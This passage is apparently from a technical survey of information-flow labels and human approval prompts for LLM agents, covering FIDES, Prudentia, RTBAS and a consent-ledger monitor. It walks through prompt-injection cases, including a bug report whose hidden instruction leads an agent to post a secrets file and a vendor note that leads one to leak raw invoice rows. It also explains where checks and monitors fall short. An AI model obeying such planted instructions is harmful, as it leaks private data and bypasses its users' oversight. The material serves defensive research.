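Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to drop the labels of documents that an answer did not need. Their software first runs the model on all the documents, C, and obtains an answer, y. It then tries a less restrictive label ℓ and keeps only C_ℓ, the documents that ℓ allows. It measures how surprising the model finds the old answer given this smaller set, using a standard score called perplexity, which rises with surprise. The label ℓ is acceptable if

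perplexity(y given C_ℓ) − perplexity(y given C) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. The search continues toward less restrictive labels until no further step is acceptable. Finally, the software runs the model again on the smaller set and returns the new answer with the new label.

The last step is essential because, if the software wrongly judged a document unimportant, the new answer may be worse but can't include anything from a document the model didn't receive. In Ana's case, removing the budget summary should hardly affect the probability the model assigns to a draft that only confirms a delivery week. The agent would redraft from the email alone, and the supplier could read the result. Siddiqui and colleagues note that labels can also record who must authorize an action. With such labels, redrafting would remove Ben from the list of people to ask.

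Tests of the method used the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Two of the tests also included asking the model which documents had mattered.

| Test | Measure | 7B | 70B | 70B, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 questions about invented personal records | exact set of best labels | 86% | 86% | 13% |
| 647 news questions where a better label was possible | label improved | 57% | 39% | not reported |
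| 20 agent conversations where a better label was possible | label improved | 85% | 95% | 80% |

In the news test, assuming a search that always found the relevant articles, the method relaxed some labels too much. Of the labels it relaxed, 23 percent with the smaller model and 19 percent with the larger one no longer listed a source that the correct answer needed. These models are several generations old, and asking directly worked much better with the larger model than with the smaller one, so the gap between the two approaches may have narrowed since.

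The method finds documents that are enough to support an answer, which may not be the ones that produced it. In one of the paper's examples, a trusted page and an untrusted page both give the population of New York. The software can drop the untrusted page, redraft the answer and label it trusted, even if the first draft relied on the untrusted page. This is reasonable for approving a release, since the approver sees the redraft, but someone investigating why the agent acted as it did would need the original inputs.

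The choice of documents probably also leaks a little information. The software compares the draft with and without the secret files, so their contents can affect whether a message goes out without a prompt. The redraft does not remove this implicit flow. An outsider can also bring the prompts back by supplying distracting material that stops the label from improving.

### Screening the history before each action

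Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, apply a similar idea to an agent's tool calls. Their system divides the conversation into labelled regions and, before each step, proceeds as follows:

1. A screener predicts which regions the next step depends on.
2. The system joins the labels of those regions.
3. It hides every region whose label the joined label does not cover.
4. The agent's model proposes a tool call from what remains.
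5. If the joined label breaks the policy for that tool, the system asks the user.

One of the two screeners is a second language model that reads the numbered regions and identifies the relevant ones. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, a measure of how strongly a model's output responds to each part of its input. Trained on 40 labelled cases, it reached 81 percent accuracy on held-out data.

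A screening mistake affects the work more than the security. The agent may write a poor memo if the screener overlooks the budget summary and the system hides it, while Ana gets an unnecessary prompt if the screener includes the summary when it isn't needed. In the AgentDojo tests, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke its policy, and the agent completed about 2 percent fewer tasks under attack than with no defence. The policy did not cover one possible attack because it was in text that the system had labelled as the user's own and therefore trusted.

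No person took part in those tests, and the software skipped any call that needed confirmation. As a result, the agent completed only 22 percent of attack-free workplace-chat tasks with the language-model screener and 33 percent with the attention screener. Many of those tasks require acting on text from untrusted websites, so real users would have faced frequent confirmation requests.

A separate privacy test used 37 invented tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking. Asking before every tool call produced needless confirmations in 11 of them. The language-model screener reduced this to 3 and the attention screener to 6. Each screener also failed to ask in 4 tasks where it should have. This mostly hurt the task itself, because the system withheld the private data instead of sending it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, each screener roughly doubled the running time and cost.

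Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the system correctly identified the kinds of private data that a call would reveal. This matters to approvers because someone might accept sending an airline a credit card number but not a social security number. The language-model screener got the whole set right 70 percent of the time and the attention screener 57 percent. Assuming that every call reveals everything scored about the same as the attention screener. An approver would often see a wrong description, even when the system was right to ask.

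Either method can also produce an incomplete list of sources. Both remove documents by label, so the model still sees everything the chosen label permits, including documents that the software considered irrelevant. Suppose Ben has a payroll sheet and a redundancy plan, both readable only by Ana and Ben, and the screener selects just the payroll sheet. The model still sees the redundancy plan, which may shape the memo. The label is still correct, but a list of what the screener selected would omit the plan. A safer display would list everything the model received on its final run, with the most likely influences first.

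### Tracing through tools, memory and other agents

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do. It separates use, which software can log directly, from dependence, which someone has to infer. A log can establish that Ana's agent opened the budget summary, but even a more detailed log can't establish whether the memo would have been different without it. That takes a rerun with the file removed, or a method such as information-flow tracking. The survey treats an agent's own account, such as a citation it wrote, as the weakest evidence, which fits the incomplete lineage that models wrote in *Deny Without Disabling*. An approval screen could mark the difference with labels such as "opened", "probably used" and "cited by the agent".

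Current systems such as CaMeL can trace the individual arguments of a tool call. Wang and colleagues find that tracing remains difficult when information passes through summaries, paraphrases or several steps of reasoning, all of which are common in office work. Tracing can also miss mistakes in interpretation. For example, a trace might correctly identify the budget summary as the source for a memo, even though the memo treats last year's budget as next year's.

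Memory is less developed. All the memory systems in the survey can store and retrieve information in some form, but none fully supports handling conflicts or checking a memory against its evidence. Separate security tools do most of the tracing, but they monitor a single session and do not keep their findings after it ends. Ana has this problem with the summary, which her agent made weeks before it wrote the memo.

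Passing work to another agent can also break the trace. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that when one CaMeL agent writes outside data into its instructions to a second, the second agent treats that data as a trusted request. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The instructions may not depend on any tool's output, and the data keeps its tags, so a policy in the second agent can still trace it to its original sources.

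Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL separately in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The tests used no data policies, so these figures don't include the effect of stopping for approval.

No benchmark that Wang and colleagues catalogued tests a complete chain through documents, tools, memory and other agents. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points and had no independent second coder, so they may have missed some. Few of the works reported protecting the records against later changes. Without that protection, an approver has to trust whoever keeps the log, because that person could remove the payroll sheet from the memo's history before Ana sees it.

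## Microsoft's labelled agents: from a failed check to an approval prompt

CaMeL writes an agent's program before any outside text arrives, which is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. For example, someone who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email can't say in advance which messages need a reply. FIDES, an agent design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step as it goes but hides restricted data from it until the data is needed.

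In the original design, a tool call that breaks the policy ends the task. Newer versions can prompt a person for approval instead. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes two of them: an experimental feature of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and a security module in the Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents.

### Keeping the context label low

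A FIDES agent starts with a context label of trusted and public, because its model has read only the developer's and the user's instructions. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the result's label with the context label. If the result is no more restricted than the context, the model reads it directly. Otherwise the software stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so if a tool returns a list of emails and only their bodies carry a restrictive label, the model still sees how many emails there are.

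The model can pass a variable to another tool by name, and the software fills in the contents, with their own label, just before the policy check. It can also read the variable, which raises the context label for the rest of the task. Or it can send a question about the contents to an isolated model that has no tools.

The software can restrict the isolated model's answer to a fixed format. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries at most three. FIDES adds the format to the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no taken from an untrusted email and reject free text from the same email. But twenty yes-or-no answers can together carry twenty bits, the same weakness as in Sabelfeld and Sands' credit card example.

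Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. Under two basic rules from Costa and colleagues, a call with consequences must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. With the policy checks off, practical attacks worked on every design in the comparison, including FIDES, so hiding data was not enough on its own.

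With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used o1. Both models are now old. The extra machinery for hiding and revealing data lowered task completion by 6.3 percent when the checks were off.

### Priya's figures and Marco's question

Microsoft illustrates the second rule with an accident. Alex asks an agent to handle some unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales, which only Alex and Priya may read. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the reader set

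{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco isn't in that set, so the agent can't send him a reply without review. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply without an approval prompt.

Nobody in this example plants any instructions. Marco only has to ask, and an agent that tries to be helpful may answer.

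The label would also stop a reply that only accepted a lunch invitation from Marco. A FIDES agent could avoid this prompt by leaving both emails in variables and having the isolated model draft the reply from Marco's email alone. The draft's readers would then be Alex and Marco. Copilot CLI's version relies on a context label that it updates after every tool result, which makes this version prone to label creep.

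### How labels travel between programs

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to servers that provide tools. Microsoft puts the labels in `_meta`, an optional metadata field in MCP messages. Older clients can ignore the field and still work, but without the protection the labels provide.

Each label comes with an address in JSONPath, a notation for pointing to part of a structured message. The address `$` means the whole call, and `$.arguments.content` means only the text to send. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent tries to post about a new model's announcement in a Teams channel. The whole call is labelled untrusted, but the text is labelled trusted and restricted to two readers. FIDES's variables allow such combinations, because the text can come from one source while something else has influenced the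 decision to send it.

Servers can also use `_meta` to advertise a policy for each tool. Microsoft's prototype uses Rego, a language for access rules, for these policies. A policy examines a proposed call and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". It can first query the server for facts such as who belongs to a channel.

This arrangement is safe only if the server is trustworthy, since a malicious one could mislabel its results or advertise a policy that allows everything. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, MCP clients must already treat servers' descriptions of their own tools as untrusted hints by default and decide how much weight to give them. In March 2026, a proposal for standard trust and sensitivity annotations was still a draft. Microsoft says it will work with the MCP community on a common proposal for labels and policies.

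GitHub (2026) announced in July that the next version of MCP, due on July 28, would remove sessions. Labels should work well without sessions, because the client keeps the context label and attaches it to every call. GitHub also expected more remote servers to support elicitation, in which a server sends the user a question during a task. Users might then get requests from servers as well as from the agent's own policy checks.

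### The Teams policy, branch by branch

Microsoft published the full policy for sending a message to a Teams channel. Let M be the channel's members and R the people allowed to read the message. The policy computes M − R, the members who would newly gain access, and takes the first branch that applies:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
2. If M − R is empty, allow it.
3. If M − R has zero or more members, ask a person, and list the IDs of everyone in it.
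4. Otherwise, deny.

The third condition looks odd, because every set has zero or more members. In practice the policy would reach "deny" only when it had no set to count, most likely because the membership lookup had failed. Here is how the policy would treat Priya's figures, with R = {Alex, Priya}:

| Context | Channel members | Newly gain access | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted | Alex, Priya, Marco | Marco | allow, with no question |
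| untrusted | Alex, Priya | nobody | allow |
| untrusted | Alex, Priya, Marco | Marco | ask, giving Marco's ID |
| untrusted | lookup fails | unknown | deny |

The first row follows from robust declassification. Costa and colleagues argue that releases from a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional", but they warn that models misread their users even when all the data is trusted.

The Teams policy doesn't guard against such mistakes. If a company labels internal email as trusted, which seems a natural choice, the agent could post Priya's figures in a channel that includes Marco, and Alex would see no prompt. A mail policy with the same four branches would let the reply to Marco through for the same reason. To catch these mistakes, the policy would have to compare the readers before checking whether the context was trusted.

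Public text may trigger unnecessary approval requests. The policy needs a list of permitted readers, but in Microsoft's example the label for public data is just the word "public". Unless the software expands that word into a list, the policy would find no permitted readers and request approval to post the text, listing everyone in the channel as newly gaining access.

### Turning a refusal into a request

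The Agent Framework's labels are simpler. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is public, private or user identity. The user identity level covers things such as personal data and passwords. For each tool, a developer sets the highest confidentiality level it may send and whether it may run after the model has read untrusted content.

Levels can't distinguish between Priya and Marco as recipients. If the mail tool accepts private data, the reply containing Priya's figures goes to Marco without a check. If it accepts only public data, every reply based on private email breaks the policy, including a reply to Priya about her own figures.

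The levels work better against an attack in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). A software project uses an agent to sort bug reports. A stranger files a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of the project's secrets and post it as a public comment. In the configuration that Microsoft walks through, the model reads the report directly, and the attack proceeds like this:

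1. The agent reads the report, and its context becomes untrusted.
2. The model follows the hidden instruction and opens the secrets file. The software allows this, but the context is now private as well.
3. The agent tries to post the comment. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the check fails.

By default, the framework then blocks the call and returns an error. If the developer turns on `approval_on_violation`, the framework requests approval instead, and the user can override the block. Microsoft's documentation recommends blocking for production in low-trust environments and approval for interactive use, development and testing.

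The setting covers the whole agent, so in the bug-report example it also applies to the file-writing tool, which will not run once the context is untrusted. Approving the comment would be declassification, while approving the file write would be closer to endorsement. The two requests look much alike, so a user would have to understand the label to know which decision they were making.

### What the approver sees

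According to the documentation, the framework's request contains the tool's name and the label that caused the block. For the attack above, those would be `post_comment` and "private". The project's maintainer might well approve, since posting comments is part of the agent's job. Neither item shows that the comment contains the secrets file or that a stranger asked for it.

The next table compares this request with the message from the Teams policy. It covers only the content that Microsoft documents, and an application could add more.

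| Information | Agent Framework request | Teams policy message |
|---|---|---|
| Action | name of the tool | sending a message |
| Recipient | no | IDs of people who would newly gain access |
| Label | the one that failed the check | no |
| Immediate source | no | no |
| Full lineage | no | no |
| The data itself | no | no |
| Owner of the data | no | no |

The Teams message is more useful because it describes what the release would do. But its IDs are long strings of letters and digits, so Alex would not recognize Marco unless the application looked up the name.

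Some of the other gaps are easy to fill. FIDES inserts the contents of variables before it checks the policy, so the outgoing text is available when the software asks for approval. Microsoft suggests that dialogs could highlight where untrusted data came from, or which data would go to whom. The framework's documentation lists better answers to "why was I asked to approve this?" as future work.

The sources are harder to show because the label {Alex}, like {Ana} on the memo, doesn't identify them. The prompt would help Alex more if it showed that Marco would receive text drafted from Priya's sales preview, which Marco isn't allowed to read. To show this, the software has to keep a lineage record alongside the label.

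A label can include a little of this information. GitHub's Agentic Workflows run agents on code repositories, and the release notes for the gateway behind them describe replacing a general "secret" tag with one that names the repository, in the form `private:owner/repo`. With that tag, an approver could at least see which repository the restricted data came from.

Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents*, part of a separate toolkit, goes further in its design, defining a record of each item's source, classification and any transformation, with a hash for detecting changes. In its example, five linked records connect a user's request to the final response through a customer database and two agents. The toolkit can already write provenance entries to an audit log, but the document lists linking records as planned. Each record in the example has at most one parent, but a reply based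 on two emails would need two.

### Whether Alex can say yes

Alex gets the request because Alex is using the agent. The Teams policy can return "ask" but does not specify whom to ask. In Myers and Liskov's model, the reply's label would be {Priya: Alex, Priya; Marco: Alex, Marco}, so releasing it to Marco would require Priya's authority.

Asking Alex still makes sense. Alex could forward Priya's email by hand, so the prompt gives Alex no new access to the figures. Alex also knows best whether the agent was supposed to answer Marco's question, and so is a good judge of whether the agent has gone wrong.

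Whether Marco may see the figures early is a separate question, which Priya or whoever set the release date should decide. The documented prompts wouldn't even show Alex that the restriction came from Priya's email. A company could write its policy to return "deny" for such data, and Alex would then have to get Priya's agreement outside the agent. That would be slower, but the right person would make the decision.

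If there was no outside influence, the trusted branch of the Teams policy allows the data to be released without anyone's approval, even though Priya hasn't agreed to anything.

### When the label is wrong

All of these checks assume that the data arrives with the right label. GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories, now attaches labels to many of its results when the client enables them. The package documentation on pkg.go.dev lists the rules:

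| Result | Public repository | Private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Files | public, untrusted | private, trusted |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) | public, untrusted | private, untrusted |
| List of collaborators | private, trusted | private, trusted |
| Security alerts | private, untrusted | private, untrusted |

Files in a private repository count as trusted because only collaborators can change them. This assumption is coarse, since a collaborator may paste in text from anywhere. Unlike the package, Microsoft's account also describes issues from private repositories as trusted. Under a policy like the one for Teams, that difference could determine whether an approver sees a prompt.

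A search that covers several repositories gets a single label. According to pkg.go.dev, one private match has to make the whole result private because the results arrive together and the agent can copy any of them to the same place. The label contains only the word "private", not a list of permitted readers, so the client must look up the readers when the agent tries to send something.

In May 2026 the GitHub developer gokhanarkan (2026), in *Add ifc label for search_issues tool*, proposed code that wrongly labelled search results containing both public and private issues as public. The automated tests passed because they contained the same mistake, and an automated review by Copilot led to three other fixes. A colleague then pointed out that a reader of the combined results must be allowed to read every private repository among them, and gokhanarkan reversed the rule before merging the code.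 Under the original rule, an agent could have posted private issues in public without triggering a confidentiality check.

A companion change labelled all repository search results public, including those from private repositories, on the grounds that the person searching already had access to them. But that access doesn't entitle everyone else to see the results. The current package applies the stricter rule to both kinds of search.

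Labels can also be missing. gokhanarkan's code omits the label if the server can't determine whether a repository is private, which avoids a false label but leaves the choice of default to the client. When Microsoft announced the Agent Framework feature in May, it said the framework treated a tool with no label as trusted and public, and asked developers whether a stricter default would be better. The later documentation gives the default as untrusted and public.

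Microsoft describes the new default as failing closed, meaning that a mistake leads to a refusal. This is true for integrity, but confidentiality still fails open. If a developer forgot to label the tool that reads Ben's payroll sheet, the confidentiality check would let Ana's agent send the salaries through a tool that accepts only public data. Developers can change the default to private, but more calls would then be blocked or trigger prompts.

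Coverage is also incomplete. Copilot CLI enforces policies for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server and does not yet support other servers. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels to existing servers, but for each tool someone must describe the structure of its output, write a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy. A shortcut is to rely on the server's own hints, for instance by always asking for review when a tool is marked as destructive, but under MCP, clients are not supposed to trust those hints by default.

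## Prudentia: approving an action or vouching for a source

Policy checks stop ordinary work in *SPA*, as they do in CaMeL. Girrens and Wang (2026) found that the checks cut their agent's completion rate on AgentDojo from 53 to 29 percent, mainly because legitimate plans passed untrusted tool results to actions that required trusted data.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent designed to interrupt the user less often. It runs on top of FIDES and keeps that system's labels, hidden variables and policy checks. FIDES doesn't show its model the policies, so the model may read an email unnecessarily and get no sign that its next action now needs permission until a check fails. Prudentia gives its model the policies so that it can take them into account when planning.

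### Planning before reading

Prudentia's model reads in each tool's description whether the tool may run freely or only from a trusted context. The model also tracks its own context label. Before it reads a hidden variable, it must call a planning tool and write down why it needs the contents, why the isolated model can't do the job, and which restricted tools it expects to call afterwards. The software only acknowledges the note, whose purpose is to make the model think before it reads the variable.

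The model can then either ask the user to endorse the contents, which keeps the context trusted if the user agrees, or read them without asking, which makes the context untrusted for the rest of the task. Once the context is untrusted, each later call to a restricted tool needs approval. Endorsement requires one request, while reading without it requires one for each such call. The model is therefore instructed to seek endorsement only if it expects to make more than one.

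In a sample run, a user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Neither task needs a restricted tool, so the agent reads the calendar entries and an email from the company's support address, and finishes without requesting human review. But the agent's search also found a message from an AOL address, and text that an outsider planted in a calendar entry could have led the agent to take the link from that message. The policies would not have caught this because they cover only tool calls, and the final answer isn't one.

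### Three questions for Ana

When Ana's agent wants to answer the supplier, it could in principle ask her any of these questions:

| Request | Question | What a yes changes | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an action | May I send this memo to the supplier? | no labels | one tool call |
| Endorse a source | Do you vouch for the supplier's email? | the email becomes trusted | everything the agent does after reading it in this task |
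| Declassify data | May the supplier read the budget summary? | the supplier joins the summary's readers | every later use of the summary |

Prudentia can prompt for approval or endorsement, but not for declassification. Endorsement partly resembles the "always allow" option in coding agents, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as collapsing many decisions into one grant. "Always allow" usually covers a kind of action, whereas endorsement covers a piece of text and whatever actions follow from it.

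### Ten to-do items in one email

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten tasks, each of which needs a restricted tool. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls, whereas endorsing the email takes one approval and lets the agent do all ten tasks.

Suppose Ben sends Ana such a list before he goes on leave. If she endorses the email, it gets the same "trusted" label as her own instructions, so the agent can act on it for the rest of the task almost as if she had written it. Restricted tools will run without an approval prompt, even for something that isn't on the list. The agent asks for the endorsement before it has read the email, so the later calls in its plan are partly guesses, and the agent doesn't have to follow them.

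Ana would need to read all ten items as instructions she is about to give. One of them might be a line that Ben pasted from a supplier's message, and a label naming only Ben as the email's source wouldn't reveal that. She also gives up a chance to catch honest mistakes, since with ten approvals she could notice that the agent was about to cancel the wrong meeting. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels don't catch such mistakes.

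The endorsement applies only to the variables that Ana was asked about, so it doesn't extend to an attachment. The agent is also instructed to expand only original tool results, never text that the isolated model has written from them. This restriction usually satisfies transparent endorsement, because senders can read their own emails.

The endorsement could also be narrower. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, an isolated model assigns an email one category from a fixed list, and the program endorses only that category.

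Software can also check a value before endorsing it. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes a service that releases new data only after an embargo ends, but takes the current time from the requester, who could get the data early by giving a false time. One remedy is to endorse the stated time only after checking that it has already passed. Ana's agent could use similar checks to accept items that only move her own meetings, and ask her about any that involve a payment or a new recipient. She might then get two or three requests instead of one or ten, each about something specific.

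### Whether to offer declassification

Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting the agent ask for declassification. They argue that because the appropriateness of a release depends heavily on the situation, it is better to ask about individual actions than to lift a restriction entirely. Ana's case supports them. The payroll total might be fine in this memo but harmful in a message to the supplier's competitor, and a budget summary relabelled as public could go into both.

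But trust also depends on the situation. Ana might rely on the supplier's email for a delivery week but not for a new bank account number. Prudentia's endorsement covers the whole email for every purpose, which is probably too coarse if blanket declassification is.

A more serious problem is that in Prudentia an endorsement can itself lead to a release. As in the Teams policy, a tool may send data out from a trusted context even if the recipients aren't allowed to read it. Ana's task could then go like this:

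1. The agent expects to change an order, book a delivery and reply to the supplier, so it asks Ana to endorse the supplier's email.
2. Ana recognizes the email and agrees, which keeps the context trusted.
3. The agent reads the budget summary, which is trusted but which only Ana and Ben may read.
4. It drafts the memo and sends it to the supplier. The software allows this because the context is trusted.

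If the agent had read the email without endorsement, the software would have stopped at the last step and asked Ana about the memo. Because she vouched for the email, the software skipped that question, which was the only one about Ben's payroll data. Nobody consulted Ben or told Ana that vouching would have this effect.

*The LLMbda Calculus* avoids this by keeping the two kinds of label independent, and a computer-checked proof shows that no endorsement can leak secrets to public outputs. Prudentia would also benefit from checking the readers first, as the Teams policy could, although users would then see more requests.

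Declassification can also be limited using Sabelfeld and Sands' four questions (what, who, where and when). *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies such limits to agents that pass messages to each other. Each disclosure carries a contract that specifies its purpose, recipient, permitted fields, how long it lasts, where it may go next and whether an agent may store it in memory. Anything derived from the disclosure has the same limits or tighter ones. For example, a scheduling agent that knows why someone is busy may give a coordinator only the chosen time slot, which the coordinator may use for a single turn and may not forward.

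Xu and colleagues compared this with a declassifier that released exactly the same text without a contract. Both delivered the message, but only the contract prevented unauthorized forwarding, logging, long-term storage and retrieval after expiry. With a similar contract, Ben could give one approval for sending payroll totals to this supplier, for this order, until Friday. That would cover ten messages without opening the payroll sheet to anyone else.

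The method requires developers to write the possible disclosures in advance. Software can also enforce a contract only on channels it controls, so it couldn't stop the supplier from forwarding the memo. But approving each action separately also has a weakness, since several harmless totals may together reveal a salary. An extended version of Xu and colleagues' system keeps a running estimate of how much the disclosures reveal together and holds it within a fixed limit.

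### Counting interventions

To compare agents, Kolluri and colleagues count human interventions, where one approval or one endorsement counts as one. Let vᵢ be the number of interventions in task i, out of n tasks. Their first measure, the human-in-the-loop (HITL) load, is the total over the tasks that the agent completes:

HITL load = Σ vᵢ, summed over completed tasks.

The other is the task completion rate with at most k interventions per task:

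TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n.

Suppose an agent completes three of four tasks, with 0, 1 and 4 interventions, and fails the last after 9. Its load is 5, and its TCR@0 is 25 percent, its TCR@1 is 50 percent and its TCR@4 is 75 percent.

The nine requests in the failed task don't count toward the load. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a user would notice the lack of progress and stop the agent, and they found that most failed runs consisted of repeated attempts at actions the policy didn't allow. A real user would still have to answer some of those requests before giving up. Leaving them out also lets an agent lower its load by failing the tasks that need the most approvals, so the load can be interpreted only alongside the completion rate.

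### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

The AgentDojo tests compared four agents. The plain agent asks before every action with consequences. The agent with basic labels works in the same way but asks only when a policy check fails. FIDES and Prudentia also hide untrusted data. These are the average loads over five runs:

| Model | Plain agent | Basic labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
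| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |

And these are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed without any intervention:

| Model | Plain agent | Basic labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 24.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 32.8 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
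| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 38.4 | 50.3 | 42.5 |

Basic labels removed between a fifth and a third of the interventions without changing the completion rate, because the agent took the same actions but fewer of them required intervention. With o3-mini, most of the remaining improvement came from FIDES. Prudentia's intervention load was only slightly lower than that of FIDES, by less than the variation between runs, but it completed 69.8 percent of tasks, compared with 64.3 percent for FIDES.

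Planning made a much larger difference with o4-mini and GPT-5. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed roughly half as many interventions as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 percent against 75.7). With GPT-5, it needed less than a fifth as many interventions and completed about the same number of tasks. GPT-4o was the exception. With that model, Prudentia needed three times as many interventions as FIDES, and both completed far fewer tasks than the plain agent. GPT-4o was also the only one of the four models that doesn't reason at length before answering. Newer models would probably resemble GPT-5 more than GPT-4o, but all four models tested are now old.

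These loads are totals for the whole benchmark. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, according to *The Agent Knew* (2026), so even the plain agent needed less than one intervention per completed task. The gaps also shrink if the user will accept one question per task. With o3-mini, Prudentia's lead over the plain agent falls from 35 percentage points at TCR@0 to 12 at TCR@1. The email with ten items is therefore not typical of the benchmark, and Prudentia might save more interventions in longer tasks. It also takes more computing, and with GPT-4o it cost roughly twice as much to run as FIDES, though still only a few cents per task.

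The other benchmark, WASP, has agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites where attackers have planted instructions. Across four models, the attacks diverted the plain agent in 15 to 29 percent of GitLab tests and 36 to 61 percent of Reddit tests. None diverted Prudentia, which also needed no interventions and completed at least as many tasks. These tasks suit Prudentia because an agent can upvote a post without reading it. Writing a thoughtful reply would have required the agent to process the untrusted text, making a perfect score much harder to get.

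### An approver who never makes a mistake

The AgentDojo evaluation assumes that a person approves every legitimate request and stops every action that comes from an attack. Kolluri and colleagues also counted interventions in runs without attacks, where approval was always correct. In those runs, someone who approved everything without looking would have produced the same intervention counts and completion rates as a careful reviewer, so the two measures show how often an agent asks for approval but not how well people review its requests.

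Real approvers make mistakes. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people accepted between 24 and 55 percent of unsafe requests, depending on what the prompt showed them. Fewer requests may help people stay alert, but Prudentia achieves part of its reduction by replacing several narrow questions with a broad one. If one of Ben's ten items were malicious, Ana might spot it while reading his email, or she might be more likely to spot it as a separate request to send a file to a stranger. A single question is less tiring, but ten separate requests would show her each action in more detail. Testing which approach catches more attacks would require real people and emails with planted attacks.

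Prudentia's software determines when a request is necessary, so an attacker can't prevent one by manipulating the model, but might still influence what it contains. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, and suggest that it show the labels, which attackers can't change, and where the data came from.

A request for endorsement would need to show more than where the email came from. The screen could display the agent's existing list of the restricted tools it expects to use, and prompt the approver again if the agent departs from that list. It could also list the private files that the agent has read or plans to read, since an endorsement may let their contents out. Ana would then see the budget summary and Ben's payroll sheet next to the supplier's email before she vouched for the email.

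## The Cumulative Consent Ledger: an experiment on what approvers should see

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that shows where data came from, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and tested it against three others.

The main example is an accounting task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then requests approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

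The user has permitted the mail tool and chosen the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. The problem is how the agent made the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the request to earlier events. A reviewer can recognize a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, from the request alone.

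Cumulative violations can also happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and no more than $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases, each within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. In the paper's insurance example, a manager must see any account with more than $250,000 in recent losses. The software checks an account when its documents show $210,000 in losses. A later document adds $75,000, but nothing repeats the check before the customer gets a quote.

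No single step in these examples goes wrong, so checking each step more accurately would not help. The same is true of Ana's two memos with payroll totals. The second memo's lineage wouldn't include the first, so the software would also need a record of what it had already released.

### How the monitor reaches a verdict

The ledger's evidence comes from a monitor that records the agent's tool calls, with their actual arguments and effects, and never from the agent's own account of its work. The monitor builds a lineage graph from these records, with links that mean "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to". Before the agent sends `report.csv`, the monitor works out what sending it would add to the graph. Here, the auditor would receive a file that traces back to raw invoice rows.

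But ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case. A correct file of totals would have the same invoice rows in its lineage, so joined labels would restrict both files equally. The monitor therefore has to consider what the agent did with the rows. Hossain and colleagues' version checks "summary totals only" against the recorded derivation of the outgoing file.

The monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the lineage is incomplete, "unknown". *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that some monitors need this third verdict. The paper studies monitors that collect reports from several machines, where an attacker may delay or suppress a report but can't forge one.

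Their argument carries over to the invoices. Suppose the monitor has a record of the agent creating `report.csv` but none of it opening the raw rows. Two histories fit this evidence:

1. The agent opened the rows, and the record of this went missing.
2. The agent never opened the rows.

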